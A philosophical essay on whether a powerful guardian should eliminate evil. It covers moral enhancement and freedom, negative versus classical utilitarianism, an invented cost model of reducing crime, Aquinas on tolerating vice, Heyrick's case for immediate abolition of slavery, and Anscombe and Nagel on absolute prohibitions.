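Pugh (2017), in *Moral Bio-enhancement, Freedom, Value and the Parity Principle*, notices that Harris uses "the freedom to fall" sometimes to mean the freedom to do something wrong and sometimes the freedom to choose it. A person can have one without the other. In Anthony Burgess's novel *A Clockwork Orange*, the authorities treat Alex, a violent young man, with the Ludovico technique, which makes him too sick to carry out a violent intention whenever he begins to form one. Pugh thinks this takes away Alex's freedom of action but not of choice. A revised treatment that changed Alex's feelings so that he never decided on violence would take away his freedom of choice.

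A guardian that jams weapons resembles the original treatment, and the God Machine resembles the revised one. Harris seems to think both kinds of freedom matter together because, in his view, a decision that can make no difference to the world has no moral value.

Pugh uses Aristotle to explain why someone might think so. Aristotle held that a good life consists in virtuous activity, and that having a good character isn't enough. Under the God Machine, an innocent man survives whether or not his enemy decides to spare him. If a good life requires decisions that affect such outcomes, the machine takes something from everyone, including people who have no wish to hurt anybody.

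Pugh thinks this is the best version of Harris's objection but doesn't accept it. Someone who spares his enemy might be responsible because he, not the machine, made the decision, even though the enemy would have survived anyway. Aristotle also thought that a good life needs friends, money and other things that wrongdoers can take away. So the guardian that stops a murder may protect more virtuous activity than it prevents, since the victim could never act virtuously again if killed.

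A second problem is that we already influence people's feelings without reasoning with them. Douglas (2011), in *Moral Enhancement via Direct Emotion Modulation*, gives the example of a serial philanderer who avoids situations that tempt him. He hasn't corrected any false belief, yet his strategy seems permissible. Harris answered that such a person is following a plan he chose for good reasons. But someone could also choose to take a drug for good reasons, as Pugh points out, and authorities sometimes change people's surroundings when those people haven't chosen it.

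His example is Baker-Miller pink, which a United States naval prison used to paint its holding cells in the 1970s because studies had suggested that the colour made people less aggressive. Oliver Genschow and colleagues found no such effect in a Swiss prison in 2015, but the moral question would be the same if it worked. Most people wouldn't think that painting a cell violates anything sacred. Ordinary imprisonment goes much further, since it physically prevents people from committing many crimes.

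Pugh applies Neil Levy's parity principle, that we should judge an intervention by its harms and benefits and not by whether it works through a drug or through the surroundings. Critics of moral enhancement then face a dilemma. If the freedom to do wrong has only moderate value, preventing serious harm outweighs it. If it is so valuable that nobody may ever take it away, then pink cells and prisons seem outrageous too. Critics could escape the dilemma by finding a morally important difference between drugs and surroundings. One suggestion is that people have more control over influences they can perceive, such as the colour of a wall.

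This suggestion favours the guardian's visible methods, such as a jammed lock or a street lamp, over changing people's wishes without their noticing, because people can resent what they see and argue about it at a public meeting.

### The Little Alex problem

The chaplain in *A Clockwork Orange* wonders whether a man who chooses to be bad might be better in some way than a man who has goodness forced on him. The philosopher Michael Hauskeller calls this the Little Alex problem and discusses it in *Is It Desirable to Be Able to Do the Undesirable?* (2017). He defends the view that a world without moral evil could be worse than one in which people are free to do evil and actually do it, though he admits it is hard to see how.

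His reason, as Pugh explains it, is that when other people engineer Alex to think and feel in a certain way, Alex comes under their will. That makes him a means to the end of morality, though morality is supposed to require treating him as an end in himself. Hauskeller draws on Jürgen Habermas, who feared that designing people would change how human beings understand themselves, so that they no longer saw one another as free and equal. If everyone came to see people as products, the guardian would have undermined the respect for persons that makes murder wrong.

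This explains why someone might object to treating Alex even though women, for example, are on average less violent than men and no less free. Women's gentler dispositions are not the result of anyone's plan to control them. But this is mainly an objection to controlling people by changing their dispositions, so it applies much less to a guardian that leaves Alex's mind alone and holds his wrist to stop him.

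John Danaher criticises Hauskeller in *Moral Enhancement and Moral Freedom* (2018). He denies that moral enhancement has to undermine freedom, and doubts that freedom is good in itself. He suggests that freedom is an "axiological catalyst", something that affects how much value other things have. On one natural reading, freedom makes good acts better and bad acts worse. Suppose a generous gift is worth 10 if given freely and 4 if forced, while a beating is worth −10 if the attacker chooses it freely and −4 if he lashes out during a seizure. Freedom then adds 6 to the value of the gift and subtracts 6 from the value of the beating.

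If Danaher is right, Alex's freedom gives the guardian no reason to let him beat anyone, because it only makes the beating worse. The guardian should want people to be free when they do good and should stop them when they do serious harm. Hauskeller could object that the guardian can't do both, since a person who can't do harm isn't free when he does good. But the giver in the example acted freely because he could have kept his money or spent it on himself. His gift would be no less generous if he had been unable to attack the person he gave it to.

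### The victim's freedom

The political philosopher James Sterba argues in *Is a Good God Logically Possible?* (2019) that freedom is a reason to prevent wrongdoing as well as a reason to permit it. A murderer takes away all of his victim's freedom, and a kidnapper takes away most of it. A just state therefore restricts the less important freedoms of would-be wrongdoers to protect the more important freedoms of their would-be victims. Sterba thinks a good God would do the same, so anyone who values freedom should want God to intervene more often. He concludes that the free-will defence fails and that the evil that exists is logically incompatible with a good God.

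He supports this with three requirements for preventing evil, which we can put roughly as follows:

- Prevent the significant, and especially the horrendous, consequences of immoral actions when you can easily do so without violating anyone's rights.
- Do not permit such consequences just to provide people with goods that they would morally prefer not to have.
- Do not permit such consequences in order to give people goods that they have no right to, when there are countless unobjectionable ways of providing those goods.

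The second requirement deals with goods such as the chance to forgive an attacker. A decent person would rather the attack had never happened than have that chance. The third deals with goods such as courage, which the townspeople can develop by fighting fires.

Sterba's requirements are about consequences and can be met without interfering with a wrongdoer's thoughts, so they avoid many of the objections to the God Machine. The guardian could let a man plan a murder, buy the poison and pour it into the glass, but then knock the glass over before anyone drinks. The man would still have freely made a wicked choice, and the town could blame him for it. He would lose only the success of his plan, and it is hard to argue that he had a claim to that.

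In *On James Sterba's Refutation of Theistic Arguments to Justify Suffering* (2021), the philosopher Bruce Reichenbach replies on behalf of theists that if God applied Sterba's principles consistently, God would have to remove all moral and natural evils, not just the horrendous ones. He argues that people could then no longer make real moral decisions and would lack the knowledge needed for moral judgements. Sterba answered that God could limit his intervention, but Reichenbach thinks no such middle position is stable.

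His worry is reasonable in the case of an omnipotent God. Once God has prevented all the murders, assaults become the worst wrongs left, and God could prevent those just as easily. But states have long taken a middle position, forbidding assault and leaving most lies alone, partly because policing lies would be expensive and intrusive. A guardian that could easily stop every lie would lack that excuse and would have to compare the liar's freedom with that of the person he deceives. If a man tells a widow that her savings are safe while he spends them, her freedom matters more. But no important freedom is at stake if he falsely tells her that he likes her hat, so the guardian has no good reason to take his away. Sterba's comparison therefore limits which wrongs the guardian should prevent, though the limit is not sharp.

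### Handing decisions over

People may also lose the freedom to do wrong when someone or something else decides for them. In *Automated decision-making and the problem of evil* (2023), Andrea Berber considers a future in which AI systems make high-stakes decisions that people now make. If the systems decided better, there would be less preventable evil. But people might stop being moral agents, who make choices and answer for them, and become merely moral patients, who are affected by the choices of others. Berber's dilemma is whether to reduce evil or preserve human moral agency.

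In one respect, automation threatens agency more than the God Machine does, because the God Machine cancels only the gravest wrong decisions and leaves people free to make all the good ones. A court that hands sentencing over to a computer prevents its judges from being cruel, but also from being wise or merciful. But the judges can still think and feel as they like, and they can campaign to have sentencing returned to them.

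Berber argues for settling the question domain by domain, which seems sensible because the evil and the agency at stake vary widely. When an official decides whether to jail someone before trial, the prisoner suffers most from a mistake, and preserving the official's chance to exercise moral judgement is a poor reason to make mistakes more likely. If an automated system made fewer serious errors, the case for using it would be strong. Forgiving a brother is different. A computer could perhaps predict better than either brother whether they would be happier reconciled, but if it made the decision, neither would have forgiven the other.

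## Consequentialism and the cost of removing the last evil

A consequentialist guardian would count lost freedom among the downsides of preventing wrongs, along with the watchmen's wages, the occasional mistaken arrest and the fright people feel when it searches their homes. These downsides usually grow as wrongdoing gets rarer, because a sensible guardian stops the easiest wrongs first. Whether it should go on to stop the last wrong depends on how bad that wrong is, how serious the downsides of stopping it are, and how we weigh the two. Utilitarians, who hold that only well-being makes an outcome better or worse, disagree about how to weigh the suffering a wrong causes against the happiness lost in preventing it.

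### Weighing suffering against happiness

Classical utilitarians give suffering and happiness equal weight, so for them the right act leaves the greatest total of happiness minus suffering. Negative utilitarians give suffering more weight, or all of it. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2013), in *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian*, distinguishes four versions of their view:

- Absolute: only suffering counts.
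- Lexical: happiness counts too, but no amount of it can outweigh any suffering, so it only breaks ties. (In a dictionary, likewise, the second letter matters only between words with the same first letter.)
- Lexical threshold: happiness can outweigh minor suffering, but some suffering is so bad that no happiness can outweigh it.
- Weak: suffering counts for more than happiness, at some finite rate.

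Suppose a town's summer festival produces 100 units of happiness, but every year a drunk assaults someone there and causes 10 units of suffering. The guardian can prevent the assault only by cancelling the festival, and nobody would suffer from missing it. A classical utilitarian guardian would let the festival go ahead, for a net gain of 90 units. An absolute or lexical negative utilitarian would cancel it, even if the only harm were a stubbed toe. A weak negative utilitarian would cancel it only if suffering counted more than ten times as much as happiness. On the threshold view, the decision depends on whether the assault usually leaves the victim bruised or maimed.

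None of these guardians objects to wrongdoing as such. If a white lie cheers someone up and has no other effects, no utilitarian has a reason to prevent it, so even the strictest negative utilitarian would not aim for a town without lies.

Negative utilitarianism grew out of a few remarks by Karl Popper, the philosopher of science. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* collects passages in which he argued that someone else's suffering calls on us directly to help, whereas nothing comparable calls on us to add to the happiness of a person whose life is already going well. He denied that pain is just negative pleasure on a single scale, and he thought one person's pleasure could not outweigh another person's pain.

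Popper (1945) also gave political reasons in *The Open Society and Its Enemies*. People who suffer can judge their own condition, he argued, and others can hardly claim they would want to change places with them. People find it much harder to agree on what an ideal society would be like. He also feared that rulers who try to make people happy will impose their own values on them and excuse misery by promising happiness later.

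A classical utilitarian could accept all the political reasons, since they concern which aim works better when fallible governments pursue it. Ord thinks it perfectly reasonable to hold that relieving suffering is often the most effective way to do good. The moral claim is harder to assess because the suffering man in Popper's example is both in pain and worse off than the happy man, and we may want to help him because he is worse off. To separate the two, Ord imagines the guardian choosing between sparing a rich and contented mayor a mild headache and giving an enjoyable afternoon to a prisoner whose life is wretched. Anyone who would choose the prisoner seems to care at least as much about helping the worse off (prioritarianism) as about relieving suffering.

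### An empty town

R. N. Smart's *Negative Utilitarianism* (1958) named the theory and made the best-known objection to it. Smart imagined a ruler with a weapon that can destroy the human race instantly and painlessly. Everyone now alive will suffer at least a little before dying naturally, so using the weapon would reduce suffering. If minimising suffering is all that matters, the ruler would therefore have a duty to use it. Smart thought this would obviously be wicked.

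The guardian could do the same on a smaller scale. If it painlessly killed everyone in the town one night, there would be no more muggings or other wrongdoing there, except the guardian's own, and nobody would be left to mourn.

Smart's cases of ordinary murder are also awkward for the theory. It implies that killing a man painlessly benefits him, because he avoids all the toothache and illness ahead of him. Even a slightly painful method might be justified, because his future ailments would usually far outweigh "the brief misery of the stiletto in his back". His family's grief would be irrational, since he would be better off. A state could stop murder from causing general chaos by licensing it.

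Popper had put minimising suffering alongside two other principles, tolerating the tolerant and resisting tyranny. Smart replied that tyranny is bad largely because of the misery it leads to in the long run, and that there is no long run once the weapon has been used. According to Ord, Popper answered that he had never meant "minimise suffering" as a criterion of right action, only as one of three rules of thumb for public policy. Smart's brother, J. J. C. Smart, agreed in *Negative utilitarianism* that a charitable reader should not take Popper for a negative utilitarian in the sense of the 1958 article. So the objection is to a theory that Popper did not hold, though others have held it since.

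H. B. Acton made a different reply in 1963. He said that eliminating suffering is not the same as reducing it, which suggests that someone could want less suffering without wanting none. Many people do want that, but a strict negative utilitarian can't, because minimising suffering means reducing it to zero if zero is possible. A guardian that stops at ten muggings when it could get to zero must care about something besides suffering, such as the lives of the people who might be mugged.

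John Watkins, writing with Acton, doubted that the weapon would succeed, because life might evolve again and turn out worse. J. J. C. Smart answered that the ruler should then destroy the plants and bacteria as well, and that even if this failed, there might still be hundreds of millions of years without pain.

### Milder versions of the theory

Someone who dislikes these results could move from the absolute version to a weaker one, but Ord objects to each of those too. He first imagines a utopia full of love and joy, with no suffering, whose people are about to lose nearly all their happiness. They still won't suffer, but their only pleasures will be the mild ones of listening to muzak and eating potatoes. An absolute negative utilitarian would not care whether this happened. A lexical one would save the utopia, because the lexical view uses happiness to break ties between outcomes with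 equal suffering. But if reducing everyone to muzak and potatoes would prevent one person from pricking a thumb on a rose thorn, the lexical view requires it.

The threshold view avoids this, because a pinprick falls below the threshold. Ord objects to it by imagining a long series of pains, from agony down to a pinprick, each barely different from the next. If each pain is only finitely many times as bad as the one below, agony is only finitely many times as bad as a pinprick. With a thousand steps that each make the pain 2 per cent worse, for instance, the agony is about 400 million times as bad. Some amount of happiness can make up for a pinprick, so a vastly greater amount should be able to make up for the agony.

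Ord allows three ways out and finds all of them unintuitive. A tiny increase in the intensity of pain might make an infinite difference, one more pinprick might do so, or there might be a point beyond which no amount of extra happiness adds any value. Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, has tried to make the first option less arbitrary by putting the threshold where the sufferer would no longer agree, at that moment, to go on suffering in exchange for something later.

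The last option is to limit the total value that happiness can have, which resembles Skelton's suggestion that a torturer's pleasure can add only so much value, however intense it gets. If all the happiness in the world could never be worth more than 1,000 units, it could not outweigh suffering worth −1,001. But a limit on the value of everyone's happiness is harder to accept than a limit on the value of one torturer's pleasure, because a billion extra happy lives would then be worth almost nothing in a world that was already doing well.

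Even so, the threshold view may best fit how people think about evil. It holds that enough happiness can outweigh shoplifting but that no amount can outweigh torture, so a guardian that accepted it would try to eliminate some evils in the narrow sense and only reduce lesser wrongs. The view has trouble with small risks. Someone could torture a neighbour with a kitchen knife, and if no amount of happiness outweighs torture, it seems that the benefits of cooking can't justify even a tiny chance of it. The guardian would have to confiscate kitchen knives or explain why those benefits can outweigh a small risk of torture when no amount of happiness can outweigh torture itself.

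Ord argues that the weak version can make everyone worse off. Suppose all the townspeople want to train for a race. Training will cause each of them 5 units of suffering, and the race will bring each of them 10 units of happiness, with both measured by their effect on the runner's own well-being. If suffering counts three times as much as happiness, the guardian has to weigh 15 against 10 and forbid the race, even though it would leave every runner better off.

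Simon Knutsson, a Swedish philosopher sympathetic to negative utilitarianism, complained in a 2016 essay that Ord makes such claims without enough caveats or references to published replies. Knutsson's own reply is that positive well-being does not exist. When he examines his experiences, including his major accomplishments, he finds relief and the absence of trouble but nothing he would call better than neutral. On that view, the runners do not gain 10 units of anything, and the race is good for them only if it leaves them less troubled than they would have been otherwise. Knutsson grants that other people describe their experiences differently and is unsure what more he can say to them. Someone who was perfectly content before a concert and then loved it has little reason to call the enjoyment relief.

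### Whether classical utilitarians are any safer

Philosophers often treat Smart's objection as a reason to prefer classical utilitarianism, because a classical utilitarian can say that the weapon would destroy a great deal of happiness. Knutsson (2019), in *The world destruction argument*, replies that classical utilitarians face equally bad cases. In one, which Dale Jamieson described in 1984, someone painlessly kills everybody and replaces them with equally happy people. If the replacements are even slightly happier, the classical utilitarian has to say that killing everybody was right, unless another act would have had a better outcome.

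Suppose the guardian could replace the town's residents overnight with more cheerful people who never steal. The present residents have 6,000 units of happiness and 1,000 of suffering, a net total of 5,000, and the new ones would have 7,001 and 2,000, a net total of 5,001. A classical utilitarian guardian should replace the residents because the total would rise by one unit. A negative utilitarian guardian should not, because suffering would double, although it would favor killing the residents without replacing them.

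Classical utilitarians can answer that such a massacre would never have the best results in real life, or that a good person should be firmly disposed never to consider one. Knutsson points out that negative utilitarians can say the same, and that neither answer makes the killing wrong in a case where it would have the best results. He also thinks that killing to prevent suffering is easier to defend than killing to create happiness, and gives the examples of putting down an injured animal and shooting a man who is about to hurt someone. These examples don't support Smart's ruler very well, because the animal is in severe pain and the man is a threat, whereas most of the people the weapon would kill want to go on living and threaten nobody.

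The Center for Reducing Suffering reports that even Gustafsson, a critic of negative utilitarianism, grants that many common objections to the theory have counterparts that apply to classical utilitarianism, and so do little to help us choose between the two. But the objection based on Ord's race has no such counterpart. Classical utilitarians may have to approve of terrible things done to some people for the benefit of others, but they never have to forbid something that makes everyone better off.

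Clark Wolf has suggested combining negative utilitarianism with a theory of rights, under which policy makers have no right to decide whether other people's lives are worth living. This would rule out both the empty town and the replaced one. It would also mean giving up consequentialism as a complete theory, because the guardian would have to accept a constraint on how it may reduce suffering.

### Abolishing suffering while keeping life

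The British philosopher David Pearce agrees that suffering matters most, but he wants to abolish it without killing anyone. In *The Hedonistic Imperative* (1995), he argues that biotechnology could remove the biological basis of suffering throughout the living world, and that genes could make people happy all their lives. *Apocalypse Now?*, a page from BLTC Research, an organisation he founded, takes up the objection that blowing up the world would be easier. Pearce answers that nobody could painlessly plan the extinction of all sentient life, because even thinking about such a project would distress people. He adds that only human beings or their successors could relieve the suffering of wild animals, so human extinction would leave them to suffer.

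These are good practical reasons, but they do not answer Smart's objection as he posed it. Smart stipulated that the weapon is instant and painless, while Pearce's programme would take a long time and leave people and animals suffering until it was finished. If the weapon killed the animals too, a guardian that cared only about suffering would still have to choose it. Pearce's proposal looks better than the weapon mainly because it leaves many happy lives, a reason available to classical utilitarians but not to absolute negative utilitarians.

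Pain is also useful. People born unable to feel it often injure themselves badly, since they don't feel the pain that would make them take a hand off a hot stove. Pearce thinks dips in happiness could serve as warnings instead, so a burn would feel less pleasant than usual but wouldn't hurt.

If Pearce's plan worked in the town, it would end suffering but not wrongdoing. A thief could still take his neighbour's savings, and the neighbour would remain cheerful. A negative utilitarian would find nothing left to put right, but anyone who thinks that theft wrongs its victim, whether or not he minds, would say that the guardian had left an evil in place.

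### The price of the last unit

Most guardians would have neither a doomsday weapon nor a cure for suffering. They would have to reduce evil gradually, giving up more for each further reduction. A simple model with invented numbers shows how they might decide where to stop.

Evil in the town starts at 100 units a year, and each unit that remains does 1 unit of harm. Reducing evil to a level *e* costs 20 ln(100/*e*) a year, where ln is the natural logarithm. This formula makes every halving cost the same, about 13.9, whether the guardian is going from 100 to 50 or from 2 to 1. The total loss is the remaining harm plus the cost:

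L(*e*) = *e* + 20 ln(100/*e*)

Going from 40 to 20 prevents 20 units of harm and costs 13.9, so it is worth doing. Going from 20 to 10 costs the same but prevents only 10. The best level is where removing a little more evil costs as much as the harm it prevents. At level *e*, removing a little more costs 20/*e* per unit, which equals the harm of 1 per unit when *e* is 20. The total loss is then 20 + 20 ln 5, or about 52.2.

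People may also gain something from struggling against evil. If that gain offsets half the harm from each unit of evil, the net harm is 0.5 per unit. The best level of evil then rises to 40 units, where the total loss is 20 + 20 ln 2.5, or about 38.3.

| Evil left | Cost of reducing it | Total loss | Total loss if struggle returns half the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| 50 | 13.9 | 63.9 | 38.9 |
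| 40 | 18.3 | 58.3 | 38.3 |
| 20 | 32.2 | 52.2 | 42.2 |
| 10 | 46.1 | 56.1 | 51.1 |
| 1 | 92.1 | 93.1 | 92.6 |

The guardian can never eliminate all the evil by this method, because the cost grows without limit as *e* approaches zero. It would need a method that removes all the evil at once, such as a device that jams every weapon and lock. Since no harm would remain, the total loss would be the yearly price of the device. The guardian should buy it only if it costs less than 52.2 a year, or less than 38.3 if struggle has the assumed value.

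If removing evil requires no sacrifice, however, zero evil is best in both cases, because the only loss is the remaining harm, and half a unit of net harm is still worse than none. The value of struggle changes how much the guardian should be willing to sacrifice to remove evil, but it would justify keeping evil that could be removed without sacrifice only if it were greater than the harm. The comparative principle rules this out for a single person's response to a single evil, but not for a lifetime of better character or the responses of a whole crowd.

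Utilitarians disagree about which drawbacks belong in the formula. If stopping the last few thefts means the watchmen miss a lot of concerts, an absolute negative utilitarian would ignore the lost pleasure and keep reducing theft forever. If it means they terrify families with midnight searches, the searches themselves cause suffering, so a negative utilitarian would stop for much the same reason as a classical one.

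The model also doesn't account for who bears the harm. A guardian could reduce evil to 20 units by protecting the wealthy streets, which are easy to patrol, and leaving all 20 units in one poor district. A prioritarian would consider those units worse than 20 units spread across the town, and might spend much more to remove them.

The economist Gary Becker worked out a fuller theory of this kind in "Crime and Punishment: An Economic Approach" (1968). He asked "how many offenses should be permitted and how many offenders should go unpunished?" His answer was the number that minimises the total loss to society, which is the damage that offences do, plus the cost of catching and convicting offenders, plus the expense and harm of punishing them. Becker noted that a state whose only aim was deterrence could reduce crime almost at will, by making conviction nearly certain and the punishment worse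 than the crime was worth to the criminal. But police, courts and prisons are expensive, and prison also harms the prisoner, so the optimal amount of crime is usually more than zero.

"Optimal" here means only that removing any more crime would cost more than it saved, not that the remaining thefts benefit anyone other than the thieves. Becker subtracted the thieves' gains from the harm to their victims. George Stigler objected in 1970 that society has no reason to value what a murderer gets out of a murder. If we leave such gains out, the optimal number of crimes falls, but it may still not reach zero because enforcement costs money.

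Better technology would lower the best level of evil further. In the invented model, if the 20 in the cost formula drops to 10, the best level also drops from 20 to 10. This fits the earlier conclusion that a good agent whose power is growing should leave less evil in place. The total loss at the best level also falls, from 52.2 to about 33.0. The guardian therefore gains less from eliminating evil completely, and should give up less than before for a device that does so.

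### When zero ends the cost

In the model, the guardian must work every year to control evil. If a single effort could keep evil at zero permanently, a much larger loss up front would be worth accepting. Gradual control loses the town 52.2 a year, or about 313 by the end of the sixth year, so a one-time loss of 300 would be the smaller total by then. If struggle offsets half the harm, the one-time loss would not become the smaller total until the eighth year.

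Scott Barrett, an economist who studies disease eradication, has emphasised this advantage. While smallpox existed anywhere, countries had to keep vaccinating people against it, which was expensive and occasionally fatal. The last natural case occurred in 1977, and once the disease was gone, they could stop. The campaign cost roughly $300 million and has saved more than $1 billion a year. Someone who looked only at the rising price of finding each remaining case might have given up just before the greatest benefit. But the benefit depends on eradicating the disease everywhere, because a country that clears smallpox from its own territory has to go on vaccinating as long as travellers can bring it back.

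This advantage is harder to get with wrongdoing than with smallpox, which people catch only from others who have it, because someone can think of stealing without ever having met a thief. A guardian that only jammed weapons and bolted doors would therefore have to keep doing so indefinitely. To stop, it would have to change people's dispositions permanently, including those of future generations, and deal with visitors from the next town. Some institutions may be more like smallpox. A slave market needs traders, buyers and laws that protect them, so a town that abolished all of these might keep slavery away with much less effort than it would need to prevent every theft.

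A one-off loss also raises a question of fairness that the sum leaves out. In a note to *The Open Society*, Popper asks whether we may condemn one generation to suffer for the sake of later ones, and distinguishes sacrificing oneself from sacrificing other people. If the 300 units are taxes spread over decades, few would object. If they are deaths in a purge this year, the victims will not be alive in the sixth year.

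### Vices that the law leaves alone

Economists mostly count the money and effort that enforcement takes. Augustine and Thomas Aquinas had already argued that enforcement can also provoke new evils. In *De Ordine*, written in 386, Augustine said that prostitutes lead shameful lives, but that if rulers drove them out, lust would throw everything into disorder.

Aquinas quotes this in the *Summa Theologiae* (II-II, question 10, article 11), where he asks whether Christian rulers should tolerate the religious rites of unbelievers. He reasons that human government should imitate God's. God is all-powerful and supremely good, yet he permits some evils he could prevent, because preventing them would remove greater goods or lead to worse evils. Human rulers may rightly tolerate some evils for the same reason.

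In another article (I-II, question 96, article 2), Aquinas argues that human law should not repress all vices. He reasons that laws are for everyone, and most people are not perfect in virtue. The law should therefore forbid only the more serious vices, which most people can avoid, and chiefly those that harm others and would make society impossible if permitted, such as murder and theft. If the law required ordinary people to do everything that the virtuous already do, they would be unable to bear it and would "break out into yet greater evils". He cites a proverb that a man who blows his nose too hard makes it bleed.

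In the model, these greater evils are part of the cost of reduction. A ban on gambling that leads to gang murders may prevent 5 units of harm and cause 15. Whether a particular ban does so is a question of fact, and Augustine gave no evidence that closing the brothels would have the effect he feared. He also did not count the harm to the women who worked in them, many of whom were slaves. A ruler can easily exaggerate the disorder that reform would cause when other people suffer from leaving things as they are.

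A guardian that could close the gambling dens and also prevent the murders would lose this excuse, but Aquinas's other point would still apply. He held that law should lead people to virtue gradually, so how much vice a ruler should tolerate depends on what people can manage. If they improve, the guardian can rightly forbid vices it once had good reason to tolerate.

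## Moral absolutism about ends and about means

Aquinas let rulers tolerate a vice when suppressing it would cause something worse. Absolutists reject some bargains of this kind, but the word "absolutism" covers three different claims:

- Absolutism about ends: we may never compromise with certain evils.
- Absolutism about means: we may never do certain acts, such as killing the innocent, whatever good would come of them.
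- Absolutism about value: no amount of any other good makes up for a wrong or, in religious terms, a sin.

A guardian that accepts absolutism about ends must aim to eliminate murder rather than settle for ten a year. Under absolutism about means, however, it may have to let those ten murders happen if it could stop them only by doing something forbidden. Absolutism about value is a claim about which outcomes are worse, and what the guardian should do does not follow from that claim alone.

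### Immediate or gradual abolition

The British Parliament banned the slave trade in 1807, and many abolitionists expected slavery itself to fade away. In 1823, planters in the West Indies still held about 800,000 people in slavery. That year Thomas Fowell Buxton, who led the cause in the House of Commons, proposed freeing children born after a set date, so that slavery would die out with their parents' generation. Under such a plan, a girl born the year before the date could have remained enslaved until her death in the 1890s.

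Elizabeth Heyrick, a Quaker from Leicester, attacked this approach in *Immediate, Not Gradual Abolition* (1824). She argued that a slave has a right to liberty and that withholding it is a crime, whatever its return would cost the planters. Someone who has cheated you out of an inheritance cannot keep it just because giving it back would ruin him. The planters wanted £64 million in compensation if they lost their slaves, and she replied that the slaves should be compensated first, for years of unpaid labour.

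Heyrick also answered three arguments for gradual abolition. One was that slaves were not yet fit for freedom. Gradualists said that nobody would put a banquet in front of a starving man or take a prisoner from a dark dungeon into the midday sun. Heyrick replied that nobody thinks a rescue from the jaws of a shark should be gradual. She added that if slavery had degraded people, keeping them enslaved until they improved was like keeping a man in a plague house until he was well enough to enjoy fresh air. She seems right, since people could have received any help they needed in adjusting to freedom after they were free.

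Another argument was that freed slaves would massacre the whites. Heyrick replied by citing the abolitionist Thomas Clarkson, who had studied the conduct of more than 500,000 emancipated people, many of them in St Domingo (now Haiti), and found no bad behaviour. She also claimed that the planters, not the slaves, had started the violence there in 1791. Her history was poor. Enslaved people began the revolt of 1791, and in 1804, about a decade after emancipation, Haiti's ruler had most of the remaining French inhabitants killed. But those killings followed a brutal French campaign to retake the colony, which its people believed would restore slavery, so they are weak evidence that freeing people is more dangerous than enslaving them.

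The last argument was political, that abolitionists who asked for too much would get nothing. Heyrick answered that the planters were just as furious about gradual abolition, so moderation had gained nothing. Delay also lost support, because people who agreed to tolerate slavery for one more year would get used to it. She urged the public to stop buying West Indian sugar and claimed that slavery would end if a tenth of the population did so.

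Only Heyrick's argument from rights is absolutist. In her other arguments, she predicts that immediate abolition would work better as well as being more just, so she never had to say what she would do if a gradual plan would free more people sooner.

The preface to an American edition of 1838 credits the pamphlet with converting Britain's leading abolitionists, but the conversion was slow. The national Anti-Slavery Society kept the words "Gradual Abolition" in its full name until 1830, when it dropped them after pressure from women's societies in which Heyrick was active. She died in 1831. At Christmas that year, tens of thousands of enslaved people in Jamaica revolted, and the authorities executed more than 300 of them. Parliament passed an abolition act in 1833, which took effect in August 1834. The act freed children under six at once, but made most other enslaved people keep working for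 their former owners, largely without pay, as "apprentices" for up to six years. It also gave the owners £20 million and the people they had enslaved nothing. After further protests, apprenticeship ended in August 1838.

The demand for immediate abolition therefore ended in a compromise, not the total loss that gradualists had feared. Nobody can say how much the demand contributed, because the Jamaican revolt and the 1832 reform of Parliament also mattered. Antigua provides better evidence about whether immediate emancipation would lead to massacres. Its legislature skipped apprenticeship and freed all enslaved people in August 1834, and no massacre followed.

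### Compromises that are never acceptable

The Israeli philosopher Avishai Margalit, in *On Compromise and Rotten Compromises* (2010), tries to identify which bargains with evil are always wrong. He thinks people should often accept some injustice for the sake of peace, but must never accept a "rotten" compromise. This is an agreement to establish or maintain an inhuman regime, a regime of cruelty and humiliation that does not treat people as human beings. A leading example is the agreement that protected slavery in the United States Constitution.

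By this standard, the £20 million that Parliament paid the slave owners was unjust, but it did not make the compromise rotten, because it was a price for ending slavery. Apprenticeship is a more doubtful case, because it kept much of the old regime going for four years.

Margalit's rule is about agreements, so an agent doesn't break it merely by failing to end an evil. Suppose a gang near the town holds a hundred captives as slaves, and the guardian frees eighty but cannot reach the other twenty. The guardian has compromised with nobody and can keep trying. Now suppose the gang will release eighty only if the guardian promises not to try to free the other twenty. That looks like an agreement to maintain slavery, so under the rule the guardian must refuse, and all hundred captives remain enslaved.

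The eighty could reasonably complain about this. A defender of the rule might say that the guardian would be trading away the freedom of the twenty, who never agreed to the deal, and that gangs would take more captives if they knew the guardian made such deals. But the prediction that gangs would take more captives will be false in some cases. Refusing to compromise with an evil can therefore leave more of it in the world.

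### Doing evil that good may come

Absolutism about means has a longer history. St Paul rejected doing evil so that good may come, and Catholic moral theology turned this into a general rule. Its best-known modern defender is the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, who in 1956 opposed Oxford's decision to give Harry Truman an honorary degree because he had ordered the atomic bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. In *Mr Truman's Degree*, Anscombe argued that choosing to kill innocent people as a means to one's ends is always murder. Truman had civilians killed to make Japan surrender, so on her view he was a murderer even if an invasion would have killed more people.

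She accepted that, as things stood, the bombs had probably prevented a very bloody invasion. But she thought the Allies had themselves created the choice between bombing and invasion by insisting on unconditional surrender. Similarly, a guardian that will accept nothing less than total victory over an evil is more likely to find that only a terrible act will achieve it.

Anscombe allowed some acts that lead to an innocent person's death. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret Anscombe* describes a doctor who gives a dying patient a drug, aiming only to relieve terrible pain but knowing that the drug will also bring death sooner. Under the doctrine of double effect, causing a harm as a foreseen side effect can be permissible even when causing the same harm as an end or a means would be wrong. But Anscombe added that an agent who causes death only as a side effect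 can still be a murderer if they are unscrupulous in considering what may happen.

Anscombe thought that absolute prohibitions would collapse without a distinction between intended and merely foreseen results. In a passage from *War and Murder* (1961), quoted in Patheos' *Anscombe on War and Double Effect*, she supposes that people are as answerable for the foreseen results of refusing to act as for their actions. On that view, if an innocent person will die unless I do something wicked, I am a murderer if I refuse, so I can only weigh up the evils.

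In *War and Massacre* (1972), the American philosopher Thomas Nagel similarly argues that an absolute ban on bringing about an innocent person's death would be incoherent, because sometimes an innocent person will die whatever one does. As he understands absolutism, it forbids us to commit murder whatever the cost, but it does not tell us to stop other people's murders whatever the cost. The guardian can always obey a rule against committing murder, even though it cannot always stop two murders that happen at once.

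The line between means and side effects is not always clear. Nagel imagines an air force that bombs a village of a hundred people because it believes twenty of them are guerrillas. Its commanders could say they aimed only at the area where the guerrillas were, and that the other deaths were side effects. Nagel therefore prefers a simpler distinction, between what we do to people and what merely happens to them because of what we do. Someone who bombs the village slaughters its civilians, but someone who gives the only dose of medicine to one of two patients does not kill the other.

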